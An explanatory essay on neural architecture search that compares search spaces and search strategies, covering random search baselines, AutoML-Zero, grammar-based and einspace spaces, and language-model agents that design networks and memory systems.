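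The smaller pattern task shows that a network can be able to represent a solution that training is slow to find. The LSTM came close to solving the task, so it could represent a nearly correct solution. But it needed 250 times as many training episodes as the plastic network, and 40 times as many units. The ordinary recurrent network's error never fell, and the experiment cannot show whether the network was unable to represent the solution or training failed to find it.

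The failures on the cue task probably happened because training did not find a way to store and use the information. Lack of memory is a less likely explanation. The four cues contain 80 bits in total, and recording which one is the target takes two more, so a recurrent network with 200 units should have enough room. However, nobody has confirmed this by building a working network of that size by hand.

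Setting every α to 0 turns a plastic network into an ordinary recurrent network, so adding plasticity enlarges the search space. A larger space usually makes a search slower, but in the pattern task the search became much faster because the larger space contained good solutions that gradient descent could reach easily. In Acrobot, fixed weights were already enough, and the extra choices slowed evolution down.

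MAML's results on the grouping task show that a proof of universality may be of little use in predicting how a method will perform in a particular experiment. MAML's accuracy was 50.2%, no better than guessing. The test allowed it only two gradient steps per trial and a network of modest size, and the proof does not guarantee success under those conditions.

Networks made of ordinary materials can sometimes do more than a researcher expects, as ANML did without its gate. GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in its input may not be another such case, because GPT-3 is a transformer. Its attention layers, which let it look back at earlier parts of the input, are a material that the recurrent networks in these experiments did not have.

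A more direct way to separate the two explanations is to keep the materials and change the search. *Per-Node Activation Function Evolution in Indirectly Encoded Substrates* (2026) comes close to this with 18 activation functions. In its evolutionary search, a small network generates the connections and weights of a larger one, and the activation function of each unit. The choice of function affected which problems evolution could solve. When gradient descent replaced evolution, the solvable and unsolvable cases swapped.

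The paper presents activation functions as determining what a network can represent. If that fully explained the results, the same functions should have failed under both methods, since a network cannot learn a solution it cannot represent. The small generating network may also have restricted which weights evolution could reach, so the two searches may not have covered exactly the same designs. Even so, the reversal means that a researcher who picks activation functions by testing them with one kind of outer loop may pick the wrong ones for another.

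## How much does the search space decide?

An architecture search consists of a search space, a search strategy, and a method of evaluating the designs it tries. White and colleagues call the space "perhaps the most essential ingredient". But finding a good network doesn't by itself show which of the three was responsible. A crude strategy in a space where most designs are good can outperform a clever one in a space where almost none are.

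### The space gap and the search gap

Let E(a) be the error of design a after training with a fixed procedure. Call the best possible design of any kind a\*, the best design in the search space a_S, and the design that the search returns â. The result falls short of the best possible design by

E(â) − E(a\*) = [E(a_S) − E(a\*)] + [E(â) − E(a_S)].

The first bracket is the space gap, the error due to the space leaving out better designs. The second bracket is the search gap, the error due to the search missing the best design in the space. Neither can be negative, and better searching can close only the search gap.

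Adding designs to a space can never widen the space gap, because every old design is still there, but it can easily widen the search gap. Suppose the best possible design has an error of 2%. In a small space, the best design has an error of 5%, and the search finds one with 5.2%. In a larger space, the best design has an error of 3%, but it is so hard to find that a search with the same amount of computation only finds one with 6%. The space gap has shrunk from 3 points to 1, but the search gap has grown from 0.2 points to 3, so the final network is worse.

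Measuring the search gap requires knowing the best design in the space, which usually means training every design in it. The space gap is harder to measure because nobody knows the best possible design. Researchers can only set a lower bound on it by finding a better design outside the space.

### Small spaces with many good designs

*NAS-Bench-201* (2020) fixes the overall network and searches only for the design of a cell, a small module that the network repeats many times. The cell has four nodes, each holding an intermediate result, and every node connects to every later one, making six connections. Each connection applies one of five operations: a small convolution, a larger convolution, average pooling (which blurs the features), a skip connection, or nothing.

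This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible cells. Many compute the same thing, because the operations leaving a node don't matter if nothing enters it. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (Lindauer and Hutter, 2019) lists about 6,000 architectures for this space. Researchers have trained all of them, so anyone can look up the best cell and measure how far a strategy falls short of it.

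The simplest strategy is random search, which draws k designs at random, evaluates them and keeps the best. Each draw has a chance q of landing in the top fraction q of the space, so the chance that all k draws miss it is (1 − q)ᵏ. This is about 0.37 for q = 1/k and 0.05 for q = 3/k, so the best draw lies in the top 1/k of the space about 63% of the time and in the top 3/k about 95% of the time. With 100 draws from NAS-Bench-201, random search has about a 95% chance of finding one of the best 470 or so cells.

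A hundred random draws will usually reach the top 1% or so of a search space of any size, even one with 10¹⁸ designs. Whether the top 1% is any good depends on the density of the space, the share of its designs that are good by a stated standard. Random search needs about 20 draws if one design in 20 meets that standard, and about a billion if only one in a billion does.

People who build search spaces often make them dense. White and colleagues observe that most popular spaces are specific to one kind of task and are based heavily on the best hand-designed networks for that task.

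Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, showed how well random search could do under these conditions. They searched the DARTS space, which has about 10¹⁸ designs, and used early stopping, training many random designs briefly and continuing with only the promising ones. They compared this method with ENAS, a leading method that uses reinforcement learning to train a second network to propose designs.

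On CIFAR-10 photographs, random search reached an error of 2.85%, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS. On the Penn Treebank, random search reached a perplexity of 56.4, compared with 56.3 for ENAS. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the search strategy, because ENAS used a different search space. DARTS, which uses gradient descent to learn how much weight to give each operation on each connection, still did better than random search, though by less than earlier comparisons had suggested.

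Li and Talwalkar then evaluated all the candidates with one shared set of weights, so that each new candidate no longer needed its own training run. Random search with shared weights set a record on the Penn Treebank and roughly matched DARTS on CIFAR-10. Evaluation that used less compute could thus produce much of the benefit that researchers had credited to complicated search strategies.

Lindauer and Hutter recommend comparing every new method with random search and with a single random design, whose expected score is the average across the space. If one random design does well, the space is probably responsible. They also report that on CIFAR-10, with the DARTS space, a better training set-up (including longer training and wider layers) added about three percentage points of accuracy, while choosing the best architecture added less than one.

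### Where random search falls short

Random search does not do equally well in every small space. Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019), in *NAS-Bench-101*, trained about 423,000 convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10, several times each. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search*, used these records to compare strategies:

| Method | Networks evaluated | Test accuracy |
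|---|---|---|
| Random search | 2,000 | 93.66% |
| Evolution | 2,000 | 93.97% |
| Evolution | 5,000 | 94.04% |
| Picking the best validation score | All | 94.18% |
| Highest test accuracy in the space | All | 94.32% |

After 2,000 draws, the best network by validation score should rank about 212th out of 423,624 on average, but its accuracy was still half a point below what a complete search would have given.

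The last two rows differ because a search can only use validation scores, which are noisy. Even a search that evaluated every network would usually pick one slightly worse than the best on the test images. A better strategy could close about 0.52 points of random search's full search gap of 0.66 points, and closing the other 0.14 would require better evaluation.

Wen and colleagues also tried a more informed strategy. They trained 172 random networks, or 0.04% of the space, and used the results to train a second model to predict a network's accuracy from its architecture. They then trained only the networks with the highest predicted accuracy. This strategy needed about 220 trained networks to match what evolution had achieved with 5,000.

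These results date from 2019, and search methods have improved since. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (Shukla, Sinha and Hamid, 2026) reports that methods that treat the architecture and the weights as two linked optimisation problems now generally beat methods that sample and test designs. But its comparison draws on results from existing studies, and Lindauer and Hutter warn that tables of published results often mix different search spaces and training procedures, which makes the figures incomparable.

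Comparisons within one search space are more informative than comparisons across spaces. *einspace* (Ericsson, Espinosa and colleagues, 2024) lists results on eight newer datasets that include images, text, audio and chess positions. In the DARTS space, random search averaged 80.4%, and PC-DARTS, a refined gradient-based method, averaged 80.3%. In the space of a method called Bonsai-Net, random search averaged 49.4% and Bonsai-Net averaged 80.4%. The two specialised methods did equally well, but only Bonsai-Net outperformed random search in its own space.

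### Whole algorithms from basic mathematics

A designer who wants to avoid copying human ideas can use much smaller building blocks. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) removed layers, gradients and even neural networks from the set of blocks. Each design in its search space is a short computer program with three functions. Setup prepares the memory, Predict turns an input into a prediction, and Learn runs after each training example, when the right answer is available.

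Each line of a program applies one of 65 operations to the numbers, vectors or matrices in memory. It might add two vectors or take a sine. Real and colleagues chose operations that people typically learn by high school, and deliberately left out derivatives and machine-learning concepts.

To estimate how common good programs are in this space, they ran long random searches on very easy tasks. They made the searches easier still by allowing only the necessary operations and fixing the length of each function to that of a known solution. Even so, only about one program in 10⁷ beat a standard linear model trained by gradient descent at fitting linear data. On other simple tasks, good programs were as rare as one in 10¹².

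At that density, random search must test a trillion programs on average to find a good one, and three trillion for a 95% chance of finding one. Real and colleagues' system could test up to 10,000 programs per second on each processor core, so one core would need about three years to test a trillion. Ten thousand cores could finish in under three hours. This speed is possible only because the programs and tasks are tiny. If each candidate took one minute to train, a trillion candidates would take about 1.9 million years of computing.

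These densities are also for linear data. When a small neural network generated the labels instead, random search found no solutions, so Real and colleagues had to use evolution. Their version keeps a population of programs, picks a few at random, copies the best of those with one random change, and removes the oldest program. On linear regression, it was five times as efficient as random search, and its advantage grew as the tasks became harder.

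Evolution can be much faster than random search because it keeps partial successes. Suppose a solution needs two particular lines, and a random change has a one in a thousand chance of producing each. Random search has to get both at once, which takes about a million attempts. If a program with one of the lines scores better than a program with neither, evolution can find the lines separately in about two thousand attempts. This advantage disappears if having only one of the lines doesn't improve the score.

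Evolution rediscovered several well-known techniques, with varying amounts of help from the researchers. In the experiment where a neural network generated the labels, Real and colleagues again restricted the operations and program lengths to suit the known answer. With a single task, evolution found the right form of network and wrote its weights directly into the program. With many tasks, each requiring different weights, fixed weights no longer worked, and evolution found a program that learned them by backpropagation.

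Another experiment allowed the full list of operations and programs of any length, and the task was to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The search began with empty programs and ran on 10,000 processes. The best program reached 84.1% accuracy on the final test, compared with 82.2% for a two-layer neural network and 77.7% for a linear model. It added noise to its inputs, scaled its gradients to a standard length and summed its weights over the course of training, all of which resemble techniques researchers already used.

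Some evolved programs contained expressions that happened to produce a good step size on the small search tasks but not elsewhere. After the search, Real and colleagues had to find these expressions by hand and replace them with constants they could tune. They tuned the two comparison models using as much total computation as they had used to search for and tune the evolved program.

Even this space limits what evolution can find. The programs process one example at a time, so evolution could not discover batch normalisation, which needs several examples together. They have no loops, so evolution would have to discover every layer of a deep network separately. The space also cannot express convolution, which was already standard in image recognition. People had also fixed the division of each program into Setup, Predict and Learn.

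### Spaces defined by grammars

A grammar lies between a fixed cell and a free program. It consists of replacement rules, like those linguists use to describe how sentences are built from phrases. Schrodi, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *Construction of Hierarchical Neural Architecture Search Spaces based on Context-free Grammars*, give this small example:

S → Sequential(S, S, S) | Residual(S, S, S) | conv | id | linear

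To produce a design, the search starts with S and keeps replacing each S with one of the five options until none is left. Sequential runs three parts in order, and Residual runs two parts in order with a third as a shortcut around them. The other options are a convolution, an operation that leaves its input unchanged, and a linear layer. One possible result is

Sequential(Residual(conv, id, conv), Residual(conv, id, conv), linear),

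which is a network of two blocks with skip connections followed by a linear layer.

A grammar this short can describe an enormous number of designs. Without nesting, it allows 3 expressions. With up to one level of nesting, it allows 3 + 2 × 3³ = 57, and with up to two levels, 3 + 2 × 57³ = 370,389. A third level brings the total to about 10¹⁷, although some of these expressions describe the same network.

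Schrodi and colleagues extended NAS-Bench-201 with a larger grammar. Their search could change the overall network and the contents of its convolutional blocks as well as the cell, which gave about 10⁴⁴⁶ possible designs. It chose what to try next with a statistical model that compared designs at several levels of detail, from the broad outline to individual layers.

Networks found after evaluating 100 designs per run beat the best cells in NAS-Bench-201 on all three of its datasets. On the hardest, a 120-class version of ImageNet with tiny images, the error was 48.2%, compared with 53.2% for the best previously published result. These networks lie outside the original space of 15,625 cells, so they are direct evidence of a space gap.

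Only 100 evaluations were enough in a space of 10⁴⁴⁶ designs. The grammar's parts are complete layers, which work tolerably well in many combinations, so even a huge space of them can be fairly dense in working designs. AutoML-Zero could need a trillion programs to find one that solved a simple linear problem, because most random sequences of arithmetic learn nothing.

Schrodi and colleagues got better results when they restricted the search to networks that use the same cell throughout, although this excludes most of the designs. They also point out that standard training procedures may suit familiar architectures better than unusual ones, so a good but unfamiliar design could look bad because nobody has worked out how to train it.

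In another experiment, they searched for activation functions built from simple mathematical operations. The standard ReLU gave an error of 8.93% on CIFAR-10. Random search found a function with an error of 8.91%, evolution found one with 8.47%, and their own method found one with 8.31%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the order fits the pattern in AutoML-Zero, where the search strategy mattered more when the building blocks were smaller.

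### einspace and the value of a human starting point

Ericsson and colleagues designed einspace because architecture search had not led to advances like the move from convolutional networks to transformers. They blame search spaces that left out the necessary parts.

Einspace breaks layers into smaller operations of four kinds:

- **Branching** operations copy or split the data.
- **Aggregation** operations combine several streams, for instance by adding or multiplying them.
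- **Routing** operations rearrange the data without changing its values.
- **Computation** operations change the values, for instance with a linear layer or ReLU.

A convolution consists of a routing step that cuts the image into overlapping patches, a linear layer, and another routing step that puts the results back into the shape of an image. Attention, the main component of a transformer, uses copying, linear layers, matrix multiplication and a softmax. The central rule of the grammar is

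M → M M | B M A | P M R | C,

where M is a module, B and A are branching and aggregation operations, P and R are routing operations, and C is a computation. Only the last option ends the process, so the designers had to ensure that random designs would not grow forever.

They did this by choosing the probability p of the last option. The other three share the remaining probability equally. The first creates two new modules and the third creates one. The branching option creates either two or one, depending on the number of branches, and 4/3 on average. An M therefore produces

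(1 − p)/3 × (2 + 4/3 + 1) = (13/9)(1 − p)

new modules on average. This must be below 1, which requires p to be greater than about 0.31. Ericsson and colleagues chose 0.32. The choice of p does not change which designs the grammar can describe, but it does affect how often random sampling produces each one. The density that a random search encounters therefore depends partly on such settings.

They tested several strategies on the eight newer datasets. The starting point for evolution made a large difference:

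| Space | Strategy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | ResNet-18, designed by people | 72.6% |
| einspace | One random design | 26.3% |
| einspace | Random search | 59.8% |
| einspace | Evolution from random designs | 74.7% |
| einspace | Evolution from ResNet-18 | 78.2% |
| einspace | Evolution from four human designs | 77.6% |
| DARTS | Random search | 80.4% |

Evolution from ResNet-18 ran for half as many steps as evolution from random designs, but ended up 3.5 points higher on average. It improved on ResNet-18 on all eight datasets.

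The starting point helped because each mutation replaces only part of a design. In einspace, a mutation picks one point in the series of replacements that produced the network and regenerates everything below it. Mutating a ResNet-18 therefore usually preserves most of a working structure. Random designs probably don't work, and mutations keep most of their structure too, so evolution has to use much of its search budget to rediscover what people already knew. Starting from a human design narrows the search gap but doesn't change the space gap.

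Starting the search from familiar designs also brings back human bias, since the search may never get far from them. The search strategies were simple, and Ericsson and colleagues expect better ones to use the search space more effectively.

Random search in the narrow DARTS space had the best average in the table, ahead of the wider space, largely because of one dataset made from CIFAR-10 photographs. On that dataset, random search scored 90.7% and evolution from ResNet-18 scored 60.7%. Without it, evolution from ResNet-18 would have the higher average, about 80.7% against 78.9%. On the text dataset, which is further from what the DARTS space was built for, evolution from four human designs reached 97.9% and random search in the DARTS space reached 90.1%.

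Einspace can express transformers, but it appeared seven years after them, and its designers knew which operations to include. It cannot express recurrent networks or newer architectures, such as Mamba, that also carry information forward step by step.

### What can theory say?

Two theoretical results bear on whether searching can replace human choices, but both depend on strong assumptions. One suggests that no search strategy is better than any other, and the other suggests that a learner can find its own search space.

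David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 no-free-lunch theorem applies to search over a finite set of designs. It assumes that every possible assignment of scores to designs is equally likely, that a strategy never tests the same design twice, and that only the number of tests counts as effort. Under these assumptions, all search strategies, including random search, perform equally well on average.

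Suppose there are three designs, each either good or bad, and all eight combinations are equally likely. A strategy that tests two designs will find a good one in six of the eight combinations, whichever two it picks. Using the first result to choose the second design doesn't help, because one design's score contains no information about another's.

Real architectures do not behave like this, because similar networks tend to have similar accuracies. That is why Wen and colleagues could use 172 trained networks to make useful predictions about hundreds of thousands of others. The theorem shows that a strategy can beat random search only by exploiting some regularity in the scores, not that all strategies are equally good on real problems. It is also unrelated to the space gap, because it takes the set of designs as given.

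*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011) considers how a learner could choose its own hypothesis space, the set of functions from which it may choose its answer. Experts usually supply this space by hand. It must be large enough to contain a good solution and small enough for the learner to find that solution with a reasonable amount of data.

In Baxter's model, the learner faces many related tasks from one environment and has a family of hypothesis spaces to choose from. It looks for the space H with the lowest value of

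average over tasks t of [min over h in H of E_t(h)],

where E_t(h) is the error of function h on task t. A good space therefore contains a good solution to each task, though not necessarily the same solution.

Suppose a learner is given the sine waves from the MAML experiment, and its family contains three spaces: straight lines, sine waves and complicated polynomials. Straight lines fit the waves badly. A complicated polynomial can pass through ten points from one wave and still be far off between them. After enough waves, the learner can identify the space of sine waves as the best one, and it will then need very few points to fit a new wave.

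Baxter proves that, under certain restrictions on the family of spaces, a space that works well on enough training tasks will work well on new tasks from the same environment. He also derives bounds showing that learning many related tasks together can require fewer examples of each. These results don't conflict with the no-free-lunch theorem because he assumes the tasks have something in common.

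Someone still has to supply the family of spaces, and the proof does not guarantee that the family contains a good one. The result also does not cover tasks from a different environment, or how much computation the learner would need to find the best space in a large family.

### A learning rule discovered by machine

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of what a better search space can do. It describes a search for a reinforcement-learning rule, which tells an agent how to change in response to its experience. The discovered rule outperformed leading hand-designed ones.

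Human-designed learning rules usually have the agent predict something specific, such as its total future reward, and correct the prediction as rewards arrive. Oh and colleagues' agents also make predictions with no assigned meaning. A second network, the meta-network, takes a stretch of an agent's experience as input and sets targets for the agent's actions and predictions. The agent then adjusts its weights by gradient descent to get closer to these targets. The meta-network acts as the learning rule, and each setting of its weights is a different rule.

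In the outer loop, a population of agents learned to play Atari games under the current rule, and the researchers used meta-gradients to improve the meta-network.

The resulting rule scored 13.86 on the Atari benchmark, higher than earlier hand-designed rules. This score is the average of the middle half of the results, on a scale where 1 is human performance. The rule also worked well on games that weren't used to discover it, including NetHack. A version discovered using more varied environments did better still. Some of the unlabelled predictions had come to identify upcoming events, such as large rewards and changes in how varied the agent's actions would be.

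The main conceptual advance was the new way of expressing candidate rules. The predictions had no preset meaning, so the search could find useful quantities that researchers had not thought of. A small change to the meta-network changes the rule only slightly, so gradients could guide the search. AutoML-Zero's programs are more general, but changing one line can ruin a program, and the search has no gradient to follow.

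More training environments and more computation also improved the rule, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the search space. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers had rarely compared different ways of meta-learning such rules.

Humans still set the limits of the search. Every rule it could find works by setting targets for an agent's outputs, and every agent tries to maximise a reward that the game supplies. The search does not address how to decide what to reward in a complicated real-world task. The outer loop also improves a single rule in small steps, so it is unlikely to jump to a very different idea. Someone, or possibly a language model that writes programs, would have to widen the search space before the search could find a fundamentally different kind of reinforcement learning.

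## Can machines design the search space as well?

People wrote the search space for Oh and colleagues' learning rule, as they did for NAS-Bench-201, AutoML-Zero and einspace. An outer process could also choose the search space, by running a search in each of several spaces and keeping the one that produced the best design. But it could only try the spaces someone had allowed, and those would form a larger search space. Automating the choice of that larger space would require an even larger one, and so on until a person specified what the outermost search could propose.

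Suppose ten operations are available, and each candidate space allows three of them on the six connections of a cell. There are 120 ways to choose three operations from ten, so the outer search compares 120 spaces, each with 3⁶ = 729 cells. Together they contain 67,600 different cells, and the outer search can return only these. It can never return a cell that uses four different operations, or one that needs an eleventh operation.

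The two-level search can find only the designs that a single search over the same 67,600 cells could find, but it may find the good ones sooner. If spaces that include a certain convolution keep doing well, the outer search can concentrate on those and ignore the rest. This reduces the search gap and lets people write a much broader family of spaces than they could practically search evenly. It also takes a lot of computation, since comparing all 120 spaces requires 12,000 training runs if each inner search trains 100 networks.

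*AutoSpace* (2021), an early attempt to avoid this problem, evolved the set of cells from which an image network could be built. It used gradient descent to score many cells at once, and a reference architecture to keep evolution from settling on poor ones. Ordinary search methods then did better in the evolved space than in hand-made ones. The best network reached 77.8% accuracy on ImageNet, 0.7 points more than EfficientNet-B0, a leading small network. People still supplied the operations and the rules for changing a cell.

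Language models that write code have since changed how the outermost level can work. If a design is a program, the search space contains whatever the programming language can express. Almost all the programs in AutoML-Zero's space were useless, but a language model has learned from a great deal of research code and rarely proposes random arithmetic. In most such systems, the same model invents the options and chooses among them, so it is hard to tell which it does well.

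### A search space built around a machine-made seed

Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, separated these two jobs. Their system, AgentNAS, has three phases:

1. **Design a seed.** A language model inspects the data and proposes up to eight networks at a time, each with its own training settings. The system trains them briefly and reports the scores, and the model uses these to plan the next round. After at most 160 networks, the system fully trains the best eight and keeps the one with the best validation score.
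2. **Build a space around it.** The model divides the seed into as many as 20 named slots and writes up to eight interchangeable modules for each. The overall plan of the network, including its depth and widths, mostly stays fixed. Some slots sit between modules and do nothing unless the search fills them.
3. **Search the space.** A conventional evolutionary algorithm tries up to 160 combinations of modules. It can also multiply the seed's learning rate by a factor between 0.25 and 4.

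With all 20 slots and eight modules in each, there are 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, combinations, which is roughly the size of the DARTS space. In a preliminary experiment, Jeong and colleagues gave each individual operation its own slot, which expanded the space to as many as 10⁹⁰ configurations. They judged this far too large to search and switched to whole modules. The researchers therefore decided how finely the language model could divide the seed when generating the space.

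AgentNAS was tested on 17 tasks, including sound tagging, heart-signal classification, and fluid flow prediction, and it beat all the published baselines on 11 of them. The seed alone beat the baselines on ten, so the search step added only one win, on the heart signals. On Spherical, a set of photographs projected onto a sphere, the search cut the error from 45.08% to 38.71%.

That large improvement came from a single run. When Jeong and colleagues repeated six of the tasks ten times, the average gain on Spherical was about a third as large:

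| Task | Error of the seed | Error after the search | Significant improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 47.42% | 45.21% | Yes |
| CIFARTile (tiled photographs) | 10.34% | 9.09% | Yes |
| Chesseract (chess positions) | 36.59% | 34.59% | Yes |
| NinaPro (muscle signals) | 8.10% | 8.21% | No |
| Language (identifying a language) | 1.64% | 2.10% | No |
| Darcy Flow (fluid flow) | 0.0057 | 0.0066 | No |

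The figures for Darcy Flow are relative errors rather than percentages. On NinaPro and Language, the search improved the median validation error but not the test error, so it was partly overfitting to the validation data it used to choose among candidates.

The language model's progress flattened out early. Jeong and colleagues let it keep proposing networks while the validation score improved, up to 480 in total, and compared this with switching to the conventional search at the same point. With the same total budget, switching gave better results on several combinations of task and language model. They attribute this to each proposal being close to a fresh sample. The model is given earlier results, but it does not work through combinations of choices as an evolutionary search does.

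### Where the good designs come from

To find out how much the search space contributes, Jeong and colleagues replaced the machine-made seed with a standard human-designed network and had the language model build a space around it. On Spherical, 160 evaluations in this space reduced the error to 53.51%, while einspace, starting from the same network, had reached 66.37% after 500. The machine-made space also did much better on CIFARTile, with an error of 21.99% against 39.35%, but einspace was slightly ahead on NinaPro, Language and Chesseract.

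Random search over 160 designs in the spaces that AgentNAS built around its own seeds reached errors of 0.46% on Language, 11.28% on CIFARTile and 33.51% on Chesseract. In einspace, random search over 1,000 designs reached 12.99%, 69.10% and 38.54%. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the space matters more than the search algorithm.

But the seeds themselves had errors of 0.85%, 11.20% and 33.84% in the corresponding runs, so random search barely improved on them. These spaces are dense in good designs because every design in them is a variation on one that already works. This makes them easy to search but also narrow, since no combination of modules will correct a seed whose overall plan is wrong.

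Darcy Flow shows how a machine-made search space can leave out the alternatives needed to improve a seed. Three versions of Claude proposed the same kind of seed, a Fourier neural operator, which processes its input as a sum of waves. The search improved only the seed from Claude Opus. In the space built by Claude Sonnet, every alternative for the wave-processing layers handled the waves in the same basic way, so the search had no real choice there. Opus had included an alternative that scaled each wave separately and left a simpler layer to mix the channels, and the search selected it.

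Weaker models had more serious trouble. The spaces that Claude Haiku built for Darcy Flow from its longest run repeatedly failed the validation check, and Qwen3.6, a small open-weight model, wrote defective modules for some slots. With Qwen3.6, the search helped on only one of six tasks, even though the model had found better seeds than both Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.4 on Spherical and CIFARTile. A space is harder to build than a seed, which only has to work as it is, because a space needs dozens of modules that work together, including in combinations the model has never tested.

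### What other systems leave to the machine

Other systems divide the choices between humans and machines differently. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) presents Genesys, which searches for the block of code that a language model repeats from layer to layer. One agent proposes a change to an existing block, another reviews the proposal, and others write and check the code. Genesys started from five human designs, including a GPT-style transformer and Mamba2, and its agents could consult a curated library of 297 papers.

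Writing a whole block at once usually failed, so Genesys writes one unit at a time and keeps each unit that passes its checks. This helps for the same reason that keeping partial successes helped evolution in AutoML-Zero. In a test on 100 proposals, the full system produced valid code for 92% of them, compared with about 6% when asked for the whole program directly.

Cheng and colleagues trained 1,062 of the new designs. About a thousand of the training runs used models with only 14 million parameters, and five designs went on to 350 million. Counted together, these five had the best score on six of nine benchmarks, but the best single one averaged 61.81%, against 61.78% for the GPT-style transformer. The other four had lower averages than three of the five human designs.

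*Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) divides the work between two systems. AIRA-Compose arranges known kinds of layer into a network. Its 11 agents had 24 hours to test candidates with millions of parameters, and the researchers then enlarged the best layouts to as many as 3 billion. With 1 billion parameters, these networks beat the equally large Llama 3.2, a human-designed transformer from 2024. AIRA-Design gives agents the harder job of writing new attention mechanisms. These came within 2.3% and 2.6% of the best results from human-designed models on two tests with long texts.

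The language model does much less in LLMasTool. Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, used fixed rules to extract 1,422 modules from four public code libraries. An algorithm chooses the kind of edit, such as replacing a certain module, and usually where to make it. The language model fills in the remaining details. The algorithm also records which kinds of edit have helped and uses them more often.

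By contrast, *EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) starts with only a description of the inputs and outputs. One language model uses this description to propose ideas, and another turns them into complete networks. The system keeps every network in a family tree and decides which branch to extend by averaging the best scores among each network's descendants. If four descendants score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 and the rule averages the top half, the branch scores 0.85. Averaging all four would give 0.5, and the system might abandon a promising branch because of two failed experiments.

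| System | People fixed | Size of the networks tested | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentNAS (Jeong and colleagues) | The three phases, types of slot, budgets | Small enough for one graphics card with 11 GB of memory | Best on 11 of 17 tasks against published results |
| Genesys (Cheng and colleagues) | The block's interface, five starting designs, library | 14 million to 350 million parameters | 61.81% against 61.78% for a GPT-style transformer |
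| AIRA-Compose (Pepe and colleagues) | Basic kinds of layer, 24-hour limit | Millions of parameters, then 350 million to 3 billion | 2.4% and 3.8% more accurate than Llama 3.2 for two designs |
| LLMasTool (Yoshimura and colleagues) | Kinds of edit, source libraries, starting network | Up to 1.5 million parameters in the main test | 77.8% against 76.0% on CIFAR-100 for NADER, another open-ended search |
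| EvoTreeNAD (Yu and colleagues) | Task interface, selection rule, training recipe | About 2 million to 8 million parameters | 2.05% error on CIFAR-10 against 2.08% for ProxylessNAS |

The last row shows why these results are hard to interpret. ProxylessNAS is a conventional search from 2019, and its network had 5.7 million parameters, while EvoTreeNAD's had 7.0 million. Yu and colleagues took the ProxylessNAS result from its original paper, so the two networks were not trained the same way. EvoTreeNAD's achievement is that it matched a search over a hand-made space without being given one. In a controlled comparison with 100 iterations per run, EvoTreeNAD averaged 97.25% accuracy with its tree, while repeated independent proposals averaged 96.71%.

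LLMasTool provides clearer evidence that leaving a fixed space can lead to better networks. It followed NAS-Bench-201's training procedure and size limits, and found a network that reached 77.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 73.5% for the best cell in the NAS-Bench-201 space. Like Schrodi and colleagues' results, this difference is evidence of a space gap.

### Better architecture or better tuning?

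An agent that can edit a whole training program may improve the score without improving the architecture. In AgentNAS, the language model chose the training settings along with the network. When Jeong and colleagues retrained its final networks with einspace's fixed settings, their error on Spherical rose from 38.71% to 58.83%. The error of einspace's own network was 66.37%, so AgentNAS's advantage fell from 27.7 points to 7.5. On CIFARTile, it fell from 28.8 points to 19.3. The test puts AgentNAS at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it had designed those networks to suit its own settings, but it shows how much of an apparent gain in architecture can depend on how the network is trained.

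Wijaya (2026) studied this problem in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*. An agent based on GPT-5.4 repeatedly edited a training script for a small transformer of about 8.6 million parameters. Each version trained for five minutes, and the agent kept a change only if it lowered the loss. In one condition the agent could change anything in the script, while in another it could change settings such as the learning rate but not the architecture. Wijaya also tested random architectures and the unmodified starting model, for a total of 3,106 training runs.

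If L is the average best loss in each condition, the total improvement splits into two parts:

L_default − L_full = (L_default − L_tuning) + (L_tuning − L_full).

The first bracket is the improvement from tuning alone, and the second is the further improvement from letting the agent change the architecture. On English web text, the losses were 1.153 for the default, 1.147 for tuning only and 1.123 for the full agent, so architecture changes accounted for 81% of the improvement.

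The result was different for SMILES, a notation for writing molecules as short strings of characters. Tuning alone reached a loss of 0.581, lower than the full agent's 0.586. Both had about 100 experiments per run, and the full agent spent some of them on architectural changes that did not help. The starting architecture was probably good enough. For protein sequences, the differences were too small to tell the conditions apart.

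The agent settled on different architectures for the three kinds of data. When Wijaya transferred 41 of its changes to the other kinds of data, none of them raised the loss by as much as 1%. Wijaya concludes that the architectures differed because of the order in which the agent happened to try things, not because each kind of data needs its own. That conclusion needs some caution, because the whole improvement on SMILES was only about 1.7% of the loss, and an increase just under 1% would cancel more than half of it.

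The split between tuning and architecture is also less exact than the percentages suggest. A new architecture may help only with a new learning rate, and the formula counts that joint gain entirely as architecture. Each condition had only three to five runs. When Wijaya trained 20 SMILES models for both five minutes and two hours, the two rankings correlated only moderately (0.54).

### Memory designs for agents

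Clune's group has applied the same approach to a different kind of learner, the language-model agent. Such an agent normally keeps nothing from one task to the next, because the model's weights don't change while it is in use. Developers therefore add a memory, a program that stores notes on past attempts and later puts the relevant ones into the model's input. They usually write this program by hand. In *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs*, Xiong, Hu and Clune (2026) let an outer loop write it instead.

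Their system, ALMA, keeps an archive of memory designs. In each round, a "meta agent" based on GPT-5 looks at the code and results of up to five of them, plans improvements, and writes new designs. The system tests each new design by letting an agent gather experience on some tasks and then measuring its success on others. When choosing which designs to build on, it favours those that have done well and that it has not often revisited, but it can choose any design in the archive. Over 11 rounds, ALMA produced 43 designs for each of four sets of text-based games and household tasks.

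| Memory | Average success with GPT-5-nano | Average success with GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 41.1% |
| Best of four human designs | 8.6% | 48.6% |
| ALMA | 12.3% | 53.9% |

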